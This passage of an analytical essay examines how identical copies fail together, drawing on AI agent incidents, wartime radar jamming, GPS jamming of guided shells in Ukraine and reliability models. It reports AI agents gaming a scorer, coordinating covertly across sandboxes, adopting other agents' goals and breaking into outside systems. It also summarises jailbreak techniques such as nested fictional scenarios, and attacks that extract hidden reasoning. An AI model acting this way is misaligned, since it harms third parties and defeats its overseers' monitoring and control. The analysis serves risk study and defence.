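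His main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where each agent was supposed to work alone. But the agents could all reach one internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents looking for ways to cheat on their tests turned this service into a message board, gained internet access, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

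The board began on 12 May, when an agent in an earlier training run left a note asking others for a missing file, though it judged that the note probably wouldn't work. In early July, engineers rebuilt the service after an outage and wiped the board without realizing its significance. By 8 July agents had set up a new one. They broke into Hugging Face in the following days, and an OpenAI security alert led to their discovery on 19 July.

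*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. More than 50 agents posted on the new board within a few hours of the first message. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One internal model produced nearly all the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5 percent.

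Hundreds of these agents acted on the same mistaken belief. Most already had the answers they needed, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They warned one another about this on the board. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

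It is less clear how much the agents corrupted one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The tasks discussed there support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. Copies stuck on apparently impossible tasks may have turned to cheating separately before they found the board.

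OpenAI's account also contains evidence that the agents influenced each other directly. One agent stopped because it considered an action unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted a go-ahead and a deadline. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident. Shared circumstances probably brought the agents to the board, and the messages there probably led them to go further than most would have gone alone.

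Not all the copies failed. OpenAI's account describes several agents that saw what was happening and refused to take part, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents could read the same board as the others, but their tasks, earlier steps and random draws were different. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group, but was writing on the day OpenAI published its account.

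The model's surroundings also mattered, as Schneier had said of computers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and supporting software, which were missing during the incident.

Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools.

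Better monitoring would have caught the OpenAI agents sooner. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anderson adds that the monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because a context that misleads the agents might also mislead another copy of the same model.

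## Decoys and jamming against identical weapons

Armed forces buy weapons in large identical batches, so a trick that defeats one weapon may defeat them all. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examines the consequences for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Scharre starts with a single weapon's *damage potential*, the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before someone stops it. This depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how quickly people react.

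The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that dives into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would be far more likely to come across a friendly radar. A drone with several missiles could do even more harm, because it could keep attacking the wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

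Scharre argued that planners must add up the damage that every weapon of the same type in operation could do, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the rest. Even if autonomous weapons fail less often than weapons under human control, a failure across the whole fleet could be catastrophic. Soldiers also make mistakes that kill civilians or their own side, but Scharre considered human errors "idiosyncratic". Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake, and this variety protects an army from mass failure.

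### The F-22s at the date line

One of Scharre's examples of a flaw that testing missed comes from the F-22. In February 2007, several F-22s, then the newest American fighters, left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. At the international date line, they lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications. The pilots couldn't reset the systems, so they followed their tankers back to Hawaii. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints part of a CNN interview in which the retired general Don Shepperd blamed an error in a couple of lines of code.

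Accounts differ on the number of aircraft. Scharre gives eight and describes a total computer failure. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) gives six, citing an Air Force colonel, and adds that one pilot could still contact the manufacturer from the air. An early FlightGlobal report gave twelve. Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), the Air Force's own account, doesn't say how many turned back, but counts ten that reached Okinawa a week later. The figure of six has the most direct source, though it may cover only part of the group.

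The jets had the same software and met the same unusual condition together, so having several of them gave no protection. The tankers, a different type of aircraft, kept working. The shared software also made the repair easy. Engineers found the fault within hours and corrected it in about two days, and the Air Force then applied the fix to roughly 87 jets.

### Foil strips over Hamburg

The F-22s ran into the date line problem by accident, but an enemy looks for such conditions on purpose. The British did so before their bombers attacked Hamburg in July 1943. German defences relied on Würzburg radars to direct searchlights, anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, and many of the fighters carried a smaller radar, the Lichtenstein. O'Dell explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that these radars used similar wavelengths, 53.5 centimetres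 for the Würzburgs and 61 for the Lichtensteins. A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, so strips about 27 centimetres long could blind both.

On the night of 24 July, 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. Almost immediately, radar operators saw a jumble of points, and searchlights swung about aimlessly. The British lost 1.5 percent of their bombers, compared with 7.2 percent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007) puts the losses over three raids at 2.4 percent, compared with 6 percent on earlier missions to the city. The second of these raids started a firestorm that killed more than 40,000 people.

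The Germans still had some defences that the strips didn't defeat. Their long-range Freya radars had given Hamburg more than an hour's warning, and fighter pilots could search for bombers by eye. Loss rates from O'Dell's account show how quickly the defence recovered:

| British raids | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, before the strips | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, first raid with the strips | 1.5% |
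| Hamburg, three more raids within ten days | 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August 1943 | 7% |
| Germany, average for November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Germany, average for January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Weather and routes also affected these figures, but the trend is clear. The RAF had concluded that losing 5 percent of its bombers per raid over three months would make the force unacceptably weak.

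The Germans recovered mainly by changing how they used their fighters. Before the raids, a controller had guided each fighter to a bomber within a fixed box of airspace. Now controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the whole stream of bombers was heading, which they could tell from the cloud of foil. The fighters joined the stream and hunted by eye. When the British jammed the commentary, a German forces' radio station directed the fighters by playing waltzes for Munich and jazz for Berlin, until the British jammed that too. By early 1944, most German night fighters also carried a new radar, the SN-2, which used frequencies that the strips didn't affect.

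The defence had recovered by adding different sensors and tactics, but the older radars that aimed the guns remained vulnerable to the foil. Eight months after its first use, the foil still protected the bombers from the guns on most nights. An exception was the night of 24 March 1944, when strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 bombers lost.

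### Satellite-guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself to chosen coordinates using GPS and a sensor that tracks the shell's movement. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found in 2014 that the shell could land within 10 metres of its aim point if nobody jammed it. Russia's jammers interfere with GPS reception in cone-shaped areas above the ground, and any GPS-guided weapon that passes through one of these areas may miss.

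The Washington Post reported in 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that more than half of the Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did some months later. The later rate is uncertain because Ukraine was firing far fewer shells by then and observers missed many of the impacts. Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who gave the US Congress a steeper estimate of a fall from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks. Patt thought a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

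Firing more shells helps less when they miss for the same reason. If each shell has an independent 10 percent chance of hitting, ten shells have a 65 percent chance of at least one hit. Suppose instead that jammers cover nine targets in ten, and that shells always miss a covered target and always hit an uncovered one. Ten shells fired at one target chosen at random then have a 10 percent chance of at least one hit, the same as a single shell.

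Jamming also affected weapons of different designs. GPS-guided JDAM bombs lost accuracy within weeks of their introduction, and some HIMARS rockets began to miss by 15 metres or more. Both weapons relied on satellite signals, so buying from several manufacturers would not have helped if every product used GPS in the same vulnerable way. The British Storm Shadow missile was less susceptible because it has two other navigation systems, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukraine asked for older unguided rockets, which jamming cannot affect.

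Other results in the Ukrainian assessments are harder to explain. Some guided shells from other Western countries became less effective even though they did not use GPS. Nearly 90 percent of GBU-39s, a small American bomb, hit their targets when dropped from aircraft. According to the assessments, this was because the bomb's small size makes it hard to detect, but a ground-launched version performed poorly, partly because of jamming. Closely related weapons can therefore perform very differently depending on how they are launched.

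Ukraine responded by sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing its rockets. The United States and its manufacturers delivered improved JDAM guidance in May 2023, but Russia increased its countermeasures over the summer. The hit rate was lowest in July, though the bombs still hit more than 60 percent of the time for much of that year. These fixes gave Russia a reason to look for other weaknesses, as the repairs to the Go programs did for their opponents.

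### Tyres against image matching

GPS jamming does not affect a weapon that finds its target by comparing a camera image with stored pictures, but changing the target's appearance might. In autumn 2023, Russia began laying tyres on the wings of its heavy bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize an aircraft from above.

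The missiles carry the same stored pictures, or the same model trained on them, so a disguise that fools one could fool them all. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw such weapons to empty ground. Neither Moore nor The War Zone reports a measured effect on any missile, so the tyres are much weaker evidence than the foil or the jamming. The tyres do show that Russia expected this weakness, and Moore, an American specialist, thought it plausible.

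Moore was mainly concerned with how slowly such models adapt. If retraining takes six months, the opponent can replace the tyres with something else the day after it finishes. The model would then work for about one day in every six months, or half a percent of the time. Moore therefore wanted people near the front to be able to label new images and retrain the models themselves.

Evidence from the following year is limited. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones in Operation Spider's Web. Footage examined in The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) shows drones reaching aircraft with tyres on their wings. But according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, people controlled the drones remotely through Russian mobile-phone networks. AI probably helped with aiming,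 and may have been trained on Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone attacked autonomously.

The footage therefore shows that tyres don't stop a human pilot, but not whether they would fool an autonomous drone. A target can also mislead a human pilot. Meduza's *Ukraine’s Security Service releases new drone footage* (2025) observed that the radar aircraft that two drones landed on seemed to have no engines, so the pilots may have used the drones on planes that couldn't fly.

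ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes a 2025 trial in Alaska in which Pentagon officials jammed the navigation and communications of AI-guided attack drones to see whether they could still find, follow and hit targets. A drone that passed such a trial could still be fooled by decoys, because a drone that no longer needs GPS or a radio link may rely more heavily on its camera.

### Different falsehoods for different members

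The foil and the jamming gave every affected weapon much the same bad information. An adversary could instead give different members of a group different false information, so that they stop agreeing about the situation. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that this is a distinctive danger for teams of autonomous machines, particularly when the adversary uses AI to plan the deception. The argument covers drone swarms and mixed teams of people and machines, whether or not the machines are identical.

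Their argument starts from the fact that no member of such a team sees everything. Each forms beliefs from its own observations and a few messages, acts on them, and updates them from the results. The members' beliefs can differ but must be compatible enough for their actions to fit together. Designers build these teams to tolerate noise, delays and missing messages, usually assuming that such errors are unrelated and will average out.

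An adversary can exploit that tolerance by keeping each deception small enough to pass as ordinary noise. It might alter what one drone sees, delay another's messages, and send a third a false signal that its last action succeeded. These deceptions do the most harm when the team is replanning, handing over a task or changing roles. If the drones learn from the results, the false evidence may also make their behavior diverge further. Two drones may then search the same area while another goes unwatched, even though each chose correctly given its own observations.

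Suppose the shared policy sends a boat to the northern inlet whenever the boat estimates at least a 60 percent chance that the inlet is open, and every boat currently estimates 61 percent. An opponent can then split the fleet in half just by lowering fifty boats' estimates to 59 percent. Each of the fifty would still apply the rule correctly, and an error of two percentage points would look like ordinary noise.

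The shared threshold helps the opponent, because every boat's estimate is close to it and a captured policy reveals its value. But varied thresholds would not save this mission, even without an opponent. If a hundred captains had thresholds spread evenly from 50 to 70 percent, about 55 of them would go north on an estimate of 61 percent, which is fewer than the sixty needed.

This deception also makes the copies worse at predicting one another. A boat whose estimate is still 61 percent has no evidence that the estimates of fifty others have dropped to 59, so it wrongly predicts that they will go north too.

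Imani and Lan offer an argument and a conceptual model, without an experiment or a measured failure rate. Unlike a jammer, their adversary must reach particular members at particular times, predict how each will respond, and stay unnoticed. If the members can communicate, it must also keep them from discovering the differences by comparing reports. The British tried a simple version of this deception against German night fighters in 1943, when German speakers in England broadcast false orders to the pilots. O'Dell doesn't separate its effect from that of the other jamming, so the case shows that such deception is feasible but not how well it works.

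### Human forces deceived as a body

Scharre is probably right that soldiers' individual misjudgements vary more than the outputs of identical software. But soldiers also share orders, training, equipment and intelligence, any of which can lead them into the same mistake. Scharre recommends keeping people involved as a safeguard, but people operated the Würzburg radars, and the foil put the same false echoes on all their screens. Without usable information, their differences in judgement could do little to help direct the searchlights or guns.

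British bomber crews valued their ground-mapping radar so highly that most left it on throughout a flight. The Germans learned to detect its signals, and at least once tracked the bombers when they were only 40 miles from the British coast. Hundreds of crews with different personalities had exposed themselves in the same way because they had the same equipment and the same reason to use it.

One person's decision can also create a weakness throughout a human force. The Germans had tested foil strips before the Hamburg raids, and the 1942 results alarmed Hermann Göring, head of the German air force. He banned further experiments, even those meant to find a countermeasure, in case the British learned the secret. The British had the same fear about the Germans and didn't use their own strips for more than a year, but they used the time to modify their radars to limit the effect.

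Spider's Web is a recent example of a surprise attack on a force run by people. According to CSIS, Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who didn't know what they were carrying parked the trucks near the air bases, where the cabin roofs opened by remote control. One base was about 1,900 kilometres from Ukraine and another more than 4,000, which people had generally considered far enough away to be safe. Air defences failed to stop small drones that took off just outside the bases.

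Drones got into four bases, while an attack on a fifth failed. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft, but PISM, a Polish research institute, could confirm only eight in an early assessment. The bases' defences shared an assumption that threats would come from much farther away, so the attack did not depend on the defenders of each base making a separate error about trucks.

Russia then moved many of its bombers farther from Ukraine. According to The Insider, the Far East base where the attack had failed became the main base for Tu-95MS bombers. But the aircraft return to two bases farther west for servicing, arming and refuelling, so they still share some weak points.

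Human forces differ more clearly from machines in how they recover. Over Hamburg, German pilots began searching by eye on the first night, without waiting for new equipment or orders. An autonomous weapon can switch methods this way only if its policy already includes another way to find the target, and its copies will either all have that alternative or all lack it.

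## Whether fooling one copy defeats the whole system

A trick that fools one copy defeats the whole system only if it reaches the other copies and works in their contexts, which may differ from the first copy's. It must do this before the defenders notice and repair the weakness, and it must disable more copies than the system can spare. The foil strips that bombers dropped over Hamburg blinded most of the radars they were cut for, but they didn't end the German air defence because pilots could still search by eye.

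### A thousand copies under attack

Suppose an opponent uses one exploit against a system of 1,000 copies. The opponent can reach 80 percent of them, or 800. The defenders send out a repair after the exploit has arrived at 60 percent of those, so 480 copies meet it while they are still vulnerable. The exploit works in half of the contexts a copy might be in. The expected loss is the product of these numbers:

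1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 240

If the copies' contexts vary independently, the actual loss stays close to the average of 240 copies, falling between 210 and 270 in more than 99 percent of attacks. If all the copies share one context, the average is still 240, but the exploit works on either every copy it reaches in time or none of them, so the system is equally likely to lose 480 copies or none.

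What these losses do to the system depends on its *spare capacity*, the number of copies it can lose and still do its job.

| Copies needed | Spare copies | Contexts vary independently | All copies share one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | Survives | Survives |
| 700 | 300 | Survives | Fails half the time |
| 800 | 200 | Fails | Fails half the time |

Correlation hurts the system that needs 700 copies, because that system can absorb an average loss but not a loss of 480. It helps the system that needs 800, which can't absorb an average loss and survives only if it loses unusually few copies, which almost never happens when contexts are independent.

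Most real systems fall between these extremes, since copies in the same place see much the same things. Suppose the 480 exposed copies form equal groups, with one context for each group and no connection between the groups' contexts. The system's chance of survival is then:

| Exposed copies | Needs 700 | Needs 800 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 480 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 groups of 60 | 86% | 36% |
| 48 groups of 10 | 97% | 16% |
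| 480 separate copies | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Eight separate contexts already give the system that needs 700 copies most of the available protection.

The arithmetic counts a fooled copy only as lost, so it understates the damage when that copy attacks or misleads others, as in a worm outbreak.

### Why adding copies may not help

Building more copies gives limited protection to an owner who fears losing 480 of them, because one cause can disable them all. Nuclear engineers found the same limit in backup equipment decades ago. A plant might have three cooling pumps when one is enough. If each pump had an independent 1 percent chance of failing when needed, all three would fail together one time in a million. But the failures are not fully independent, since one flood or one batch of bad bearings can stop all three.

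The *beta-factor model*, which engineers developed in the 1970s, handles this with a single extra number. Let Q be the chance that a component fails when needed, and let β be the share of Q that comes from a cause common to the whole group. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of the manual for a reliability program, calls it the most basic model of its kind, because it assumes that the common cause makes every component fail at once. For n components,

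P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The table uses a Q of 1 percent and, purely for illustration, a β of 5 percent.

| Components | Chance that all fail, no common cause | Chance that all fail, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 2,000 |

The third component adds little and the next seven add almost nothing, because no number of components can bring the risk below βQ. PTC's version of the model leaves out the second term, which makes a negligible difference with three or more components. Better maintenance of each pump doesn't help much either if it doesn't address the common cause.

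When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation ρ between two copies' errors. For deterministic copies with the same context, β is 1.

Suppose each of the thousand copies fails on 2 percent of missions, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause. Separate failures then remove about 18 copies per mission, which a system with 300 spares could easily absorb. The common cause removes all thousand copies on one mission in 500, and doubling the number of copies would not change that rate.

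The model is too pessimistic for copies whose contexts differ, because it assumes that a common cause disables either all of them or none. According to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), American nuclear risk assessments now mostly use two more detailed methods, the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models. These also assign probabilities to causes that disable only some of the components, which are the causes that spare capacity helps against.

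In another respect, all of these models are too optimistic for a system under attack. Engineers use records of past failures to estimate how often common causes occur, but those records are a poor guide once an adversary can choose when to trigger one.

### From one fooled copy to the next

Someone who sees a copy fall for a deception can work out how much this reveals about the others. Suppose deceptions of a certain kind fool a single copy with probability p. The Eckhardt and Lee model gives the chance that two copies in the same context are both fooled, and dividing that by p gives the chance that a second copy falls for a deception that has already fooled one:

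P(second fooled | first fooled) = p + ρ(1 − p)

If p is 10 percent and the first copy has been fooled, the chance of fooling the second is 10 percent when ρ is 0, 37 percent when ρ is 0.3, and 71 percent when ρ is 0.68, the average that Begin and colleagues measured between instances of the same small model. The first success guarantees the second only when ρ is 1. An adversary with a captured copy can measure the chance in that context directly by repeating the deception on it.

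It remains uncertain whether an exploit that fools one copy will also fool copies in other contexts, and exploits differ greatly in how much they depend on context. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, vary in this way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. A narrow jailbreak fools the model only for certain requests.

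An exploit that works on a copy that has just started may fail on one in the middle of a task, or the reverse. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested leading commercial models for the security company Cisco, with single messages and with attacks spread over several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different failures.

Some exploits depend little on the context, or even on the model. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one called Inception, which worked on a number of AI services. The attacker asks an AI to imagine a fictional scenario, then turns it into another where the AI has no safety rules. If an exploit like that fools one copy, it is almost safe to assume that it will fool the others, so defenders have to rely on limited reach, quick repair or spare capacity.

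### What different observations cost and buy

Divergent observations make it harder for copies to coordinate, and they also make it less likely that one deception fools everyone. A small model shows how the two effects compare. Let λ be the chance that two copies have the same context. If they do, they always make the same choice, and a deception that works in a fraction s of contexts fools both of them with probability s. If their contexts are unrelated, they match with some lower probability m, and the deception fools both with probability s². Then

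P(match) = λ + (1 − λ)m

P(both fooled) = λs + (1 − λ)s²

If m is 80 percent and s is 50 percent, moving the copies from identical contexts to unrelated ones lowers their chance of matching from 100 to 80 percent. The chance that both are fooled falls from 50 to 25 percent.

Unrelated contexts reduce coordination by the same amount for every exploit, but they reduce the chance of a shared deception by s(1 − s), where s is the share of contexts in which the exploit works. This reduction is largest, at 25 percentage points, when the exploit works in half of contexts. It falls to 9 points when the exploit works in 90 percent of contexts, and to about 1 point at 99 percent. Different observations are therefore a poor defence against a universal jailbreak or a hidden trigger that the adversary can put in front of every copy. They work best against deceptions that need particular circumstances,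 such as a dummy vessel that looks real only in poor light.

Differing observations have a second benefit that the model leaves out: one copy may see evidence that corrects the others. Suppose forty boats have concluded from a distance that a vessel blocks the northern inlet, but another boat has passed behind it and seen an empty hull. Whether that boat's report corrects the other forty depends on whether the copies can spot a false report and will listen to a lone witness.

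### Tests of lie detection and pooled evidence

Anthropic tested both abilities in its August 2026 work on groups of agents. In the lie-detection test, a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

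Anthropic compared each model with a simple rule that trusts every report and with an ideal listener that knows which source to ignore. Newer models came closer to the ideal. As the liar lied more often, accuracy at choosing routes fell to about 62 percent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5, a much stronger model, stayed at around 85 percent.

A group of copies is only as sceptical as the policy they share. The test was easier than the problem the boats face in one way, since three of the four scouts were honest. If two boats report the same dummy as a real vessel and a third reports an empty hull, the third boat's report will look like the false one.

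In Anthropic's other test, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. The agents voted after a discussion, and Anthropic counted how often a majority chose the right option over 400 episodes for each model.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models succeeded in 17 to 36 percent of episodes. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority 31 percent of the time, so discussion helped most of these groups little and hurt some. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it.

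Human groups have the same trouble. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarizes 65 studies in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and solved such problems far less often than groups with complete information. *Consilience* (2026) reports that language-model groups repeat many of these failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Copying therefore doesn't remove this weakness of committees, although the Mythos 5 result suggests that a better policy can greatly reduce it.

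Anthropic points out that reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. An agent that became more suspicious of every source would resist the lying scout better but would also be more likely to dismiss the lone witness. Human institutions deal with this case by case. A court, for instance, may discount testimony from an interested party but still hear a single witness. AI agents don't yet have equivalents.

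Cross-checking between copies also needs communication, so jamming prevents it. The boat that saw the empty hull cannot tell the other forty, so they have no second report to compare with their own. Each boat can still check its own camera against its chart and depth sounder. The reasoning required is similar to that in the lie-detection test, where the listener also worked alone, but Anthropic tested written reports from scouts, not instrument readings.

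### The race between exploitation and repair

The 60 percent in the thousand-copy example depends on whether the exploit or the repair reaches each copy first. If an opponent working at a steady pace needs D days to deliver an exploit to all the copies within reach, and the repair takes T days, the exploit reaches a fraction T/D of them before the repair does. A six-day repair and a ten-day delivery give 60 percent. Because one correction works for every copy that can receive it, T can be much shorter than the time an army needs to retrain each soldier.

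A recent case shows how well a central repair can work and the disruption it can cause. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

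Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Access returned on 1 July. A single repair covered every copy in less than three weeks, but it also made the safeguards block harmless coding requests more often. Repairs to a shared policy can easily have such side effects. For example, a fleet instructed to distrust anchored vessels would ignore the dummies but might also run into real ones.

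The exploit did very little, yet Fable 5 was out of service for all its users. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack program that Fable 5 had produced. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the eventual settlement a fragile truce.

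If fooling one copy leads the owner or a government to withdraw every copy, the whole system goes down even if the exploit never reaches the others. Anthropic's customers could fall back on its other models, which stayed online throughout, but a fleet with only one policy has no alternative.

Defenders can't start repairing a problem until they notice it, and noticing it can take far longer than repairing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, but didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts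 and found nothing else as serious.

*Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports another slow discovery. Filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. No adversary caused either delay, but both lasted long enough for one to have reached many copies.

Figures from ordinary software suggest that attackers often have time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software vulnerabilities, puts the median time from a flaw's public record to public exploit code at 5 days in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025. But the time from report to fix has hardly changed, and most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed.

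Software projects built around language models also depend on outside packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that 28 percent of the corrected versions of such packages came out after the flaw was public, a median of 25 days later. The projects that updated typically took another 11 days. In those cases an attacker would have had roughly a month to use the exploit before the repair was available, although the figures come from different collections of flaws and can't simply be subtracted.

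Flaws that involve the language model's role in a program are harder to repair than other software flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that existing repair methods fixed about 26 percent of them, a smaller share than for conventional software. The correct patch changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in language-model software. These figures concern the code around a model. A flaw in the model's weights may have no line of code to correct, which is one reason developers add classifiers instead.

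### Whether repairs hold

Some repairs do stop the attack that prompted them. The software writer Simon Willison describes research on the hidden reasoning that AI companies return to users in encrypted form. Every model in a family used the same key, so an attacker could take a strong model's encrypted reasoning, give it to the weakest model in the family and get that model to write it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to exploit. After the researchers told the companies, the same attacks stopped working.

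The evidence on jailbreaks is less encouraging. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. The researcher later retried one of them, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. This is one person's claim on a news site, so it is weak evidence about how often repairs fail. But it suggests that defenders should test a repair against the original exploit before considering the copies safe.

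Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers attack leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than 7 hours to break the later one. Davies credits targeted investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Protection also varied within a single model, where getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours and getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes.

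The team still broke every model it tested. Davies, who calls time-to-break a rough measure, added that attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. Seven hours of searching also comes to only about 25 seconds per copy when spread over a thousand copies.

Jasmine Cui, a researcher quoted in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, explains why new attacks keep appearing. Developers collect known attacks, sometimes using another AI to find them, and train the next model to resist them and similar ones. Cui compares this to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and no list is complete. The repaired versions of KataGo were likewise vulnerable to new variants of the cyclic attack.

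### Copies that no repair can reach

This assumes the copies can receive a repair. Anthropic could protect every user of Fable 5 at once because the model runs on servers that the company and its partners control. A boat at sea with a jammed radio keeps the flaw until it returns to harbour, however quickly engineers find a fix. Even without jamming, an opponent can strike before a repair exists by keeping an exploit secret until it is ready to use it on all the copies at once.

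In the thousand-copy example, either method exposes all 800 copies within reach instead of 480. If their contexts vary independently, the system loses about 400 copies and keeps about 600. If they share one context, it loses 800 or none. A system that needs 700 copies was safe with independent contexts as long as repairs could reach it. Without repairs, it is almost certain to fail with independent contexts, and its only real chance of survival is for all the copies to share a context in which the exploit does not work.

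## Making copies differ, and what it costs in coordination

When a copy can't receive repairs, its protection depends on differences its owner arranged in advance. These differences make coordination harder, because copies predict one another by assuming they are alike. The table lists six remedies.

| Remedy | What it decorrelates | What prediction it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private random draws | The copies' choices, from one another and from the adversary's forecast | Copies can forecast only the odds of each choice |
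| Shared secret randomness | The common plan, from the adversary's forecast | None, while the secret is safe |
| Different roles | Errors that depend on instructions | Copies must know who has which role |
| Different sensors | Errors that depend on one kind of sensor | Copies can't tell what another has perceived |
| Separately trained models | Errors that arise in training | Copies can't run their own policy to forecast another's choice |
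| Shared conventions over different internals | Errors of perception and judgement | Copies know the rule another applies, but not the facts it applies it to |

### The four-site game

Suppose two copies must meet at one of four sites without communicating, and an adversary who knows their policy ambushes one site. The copies win if they meet at any other site.

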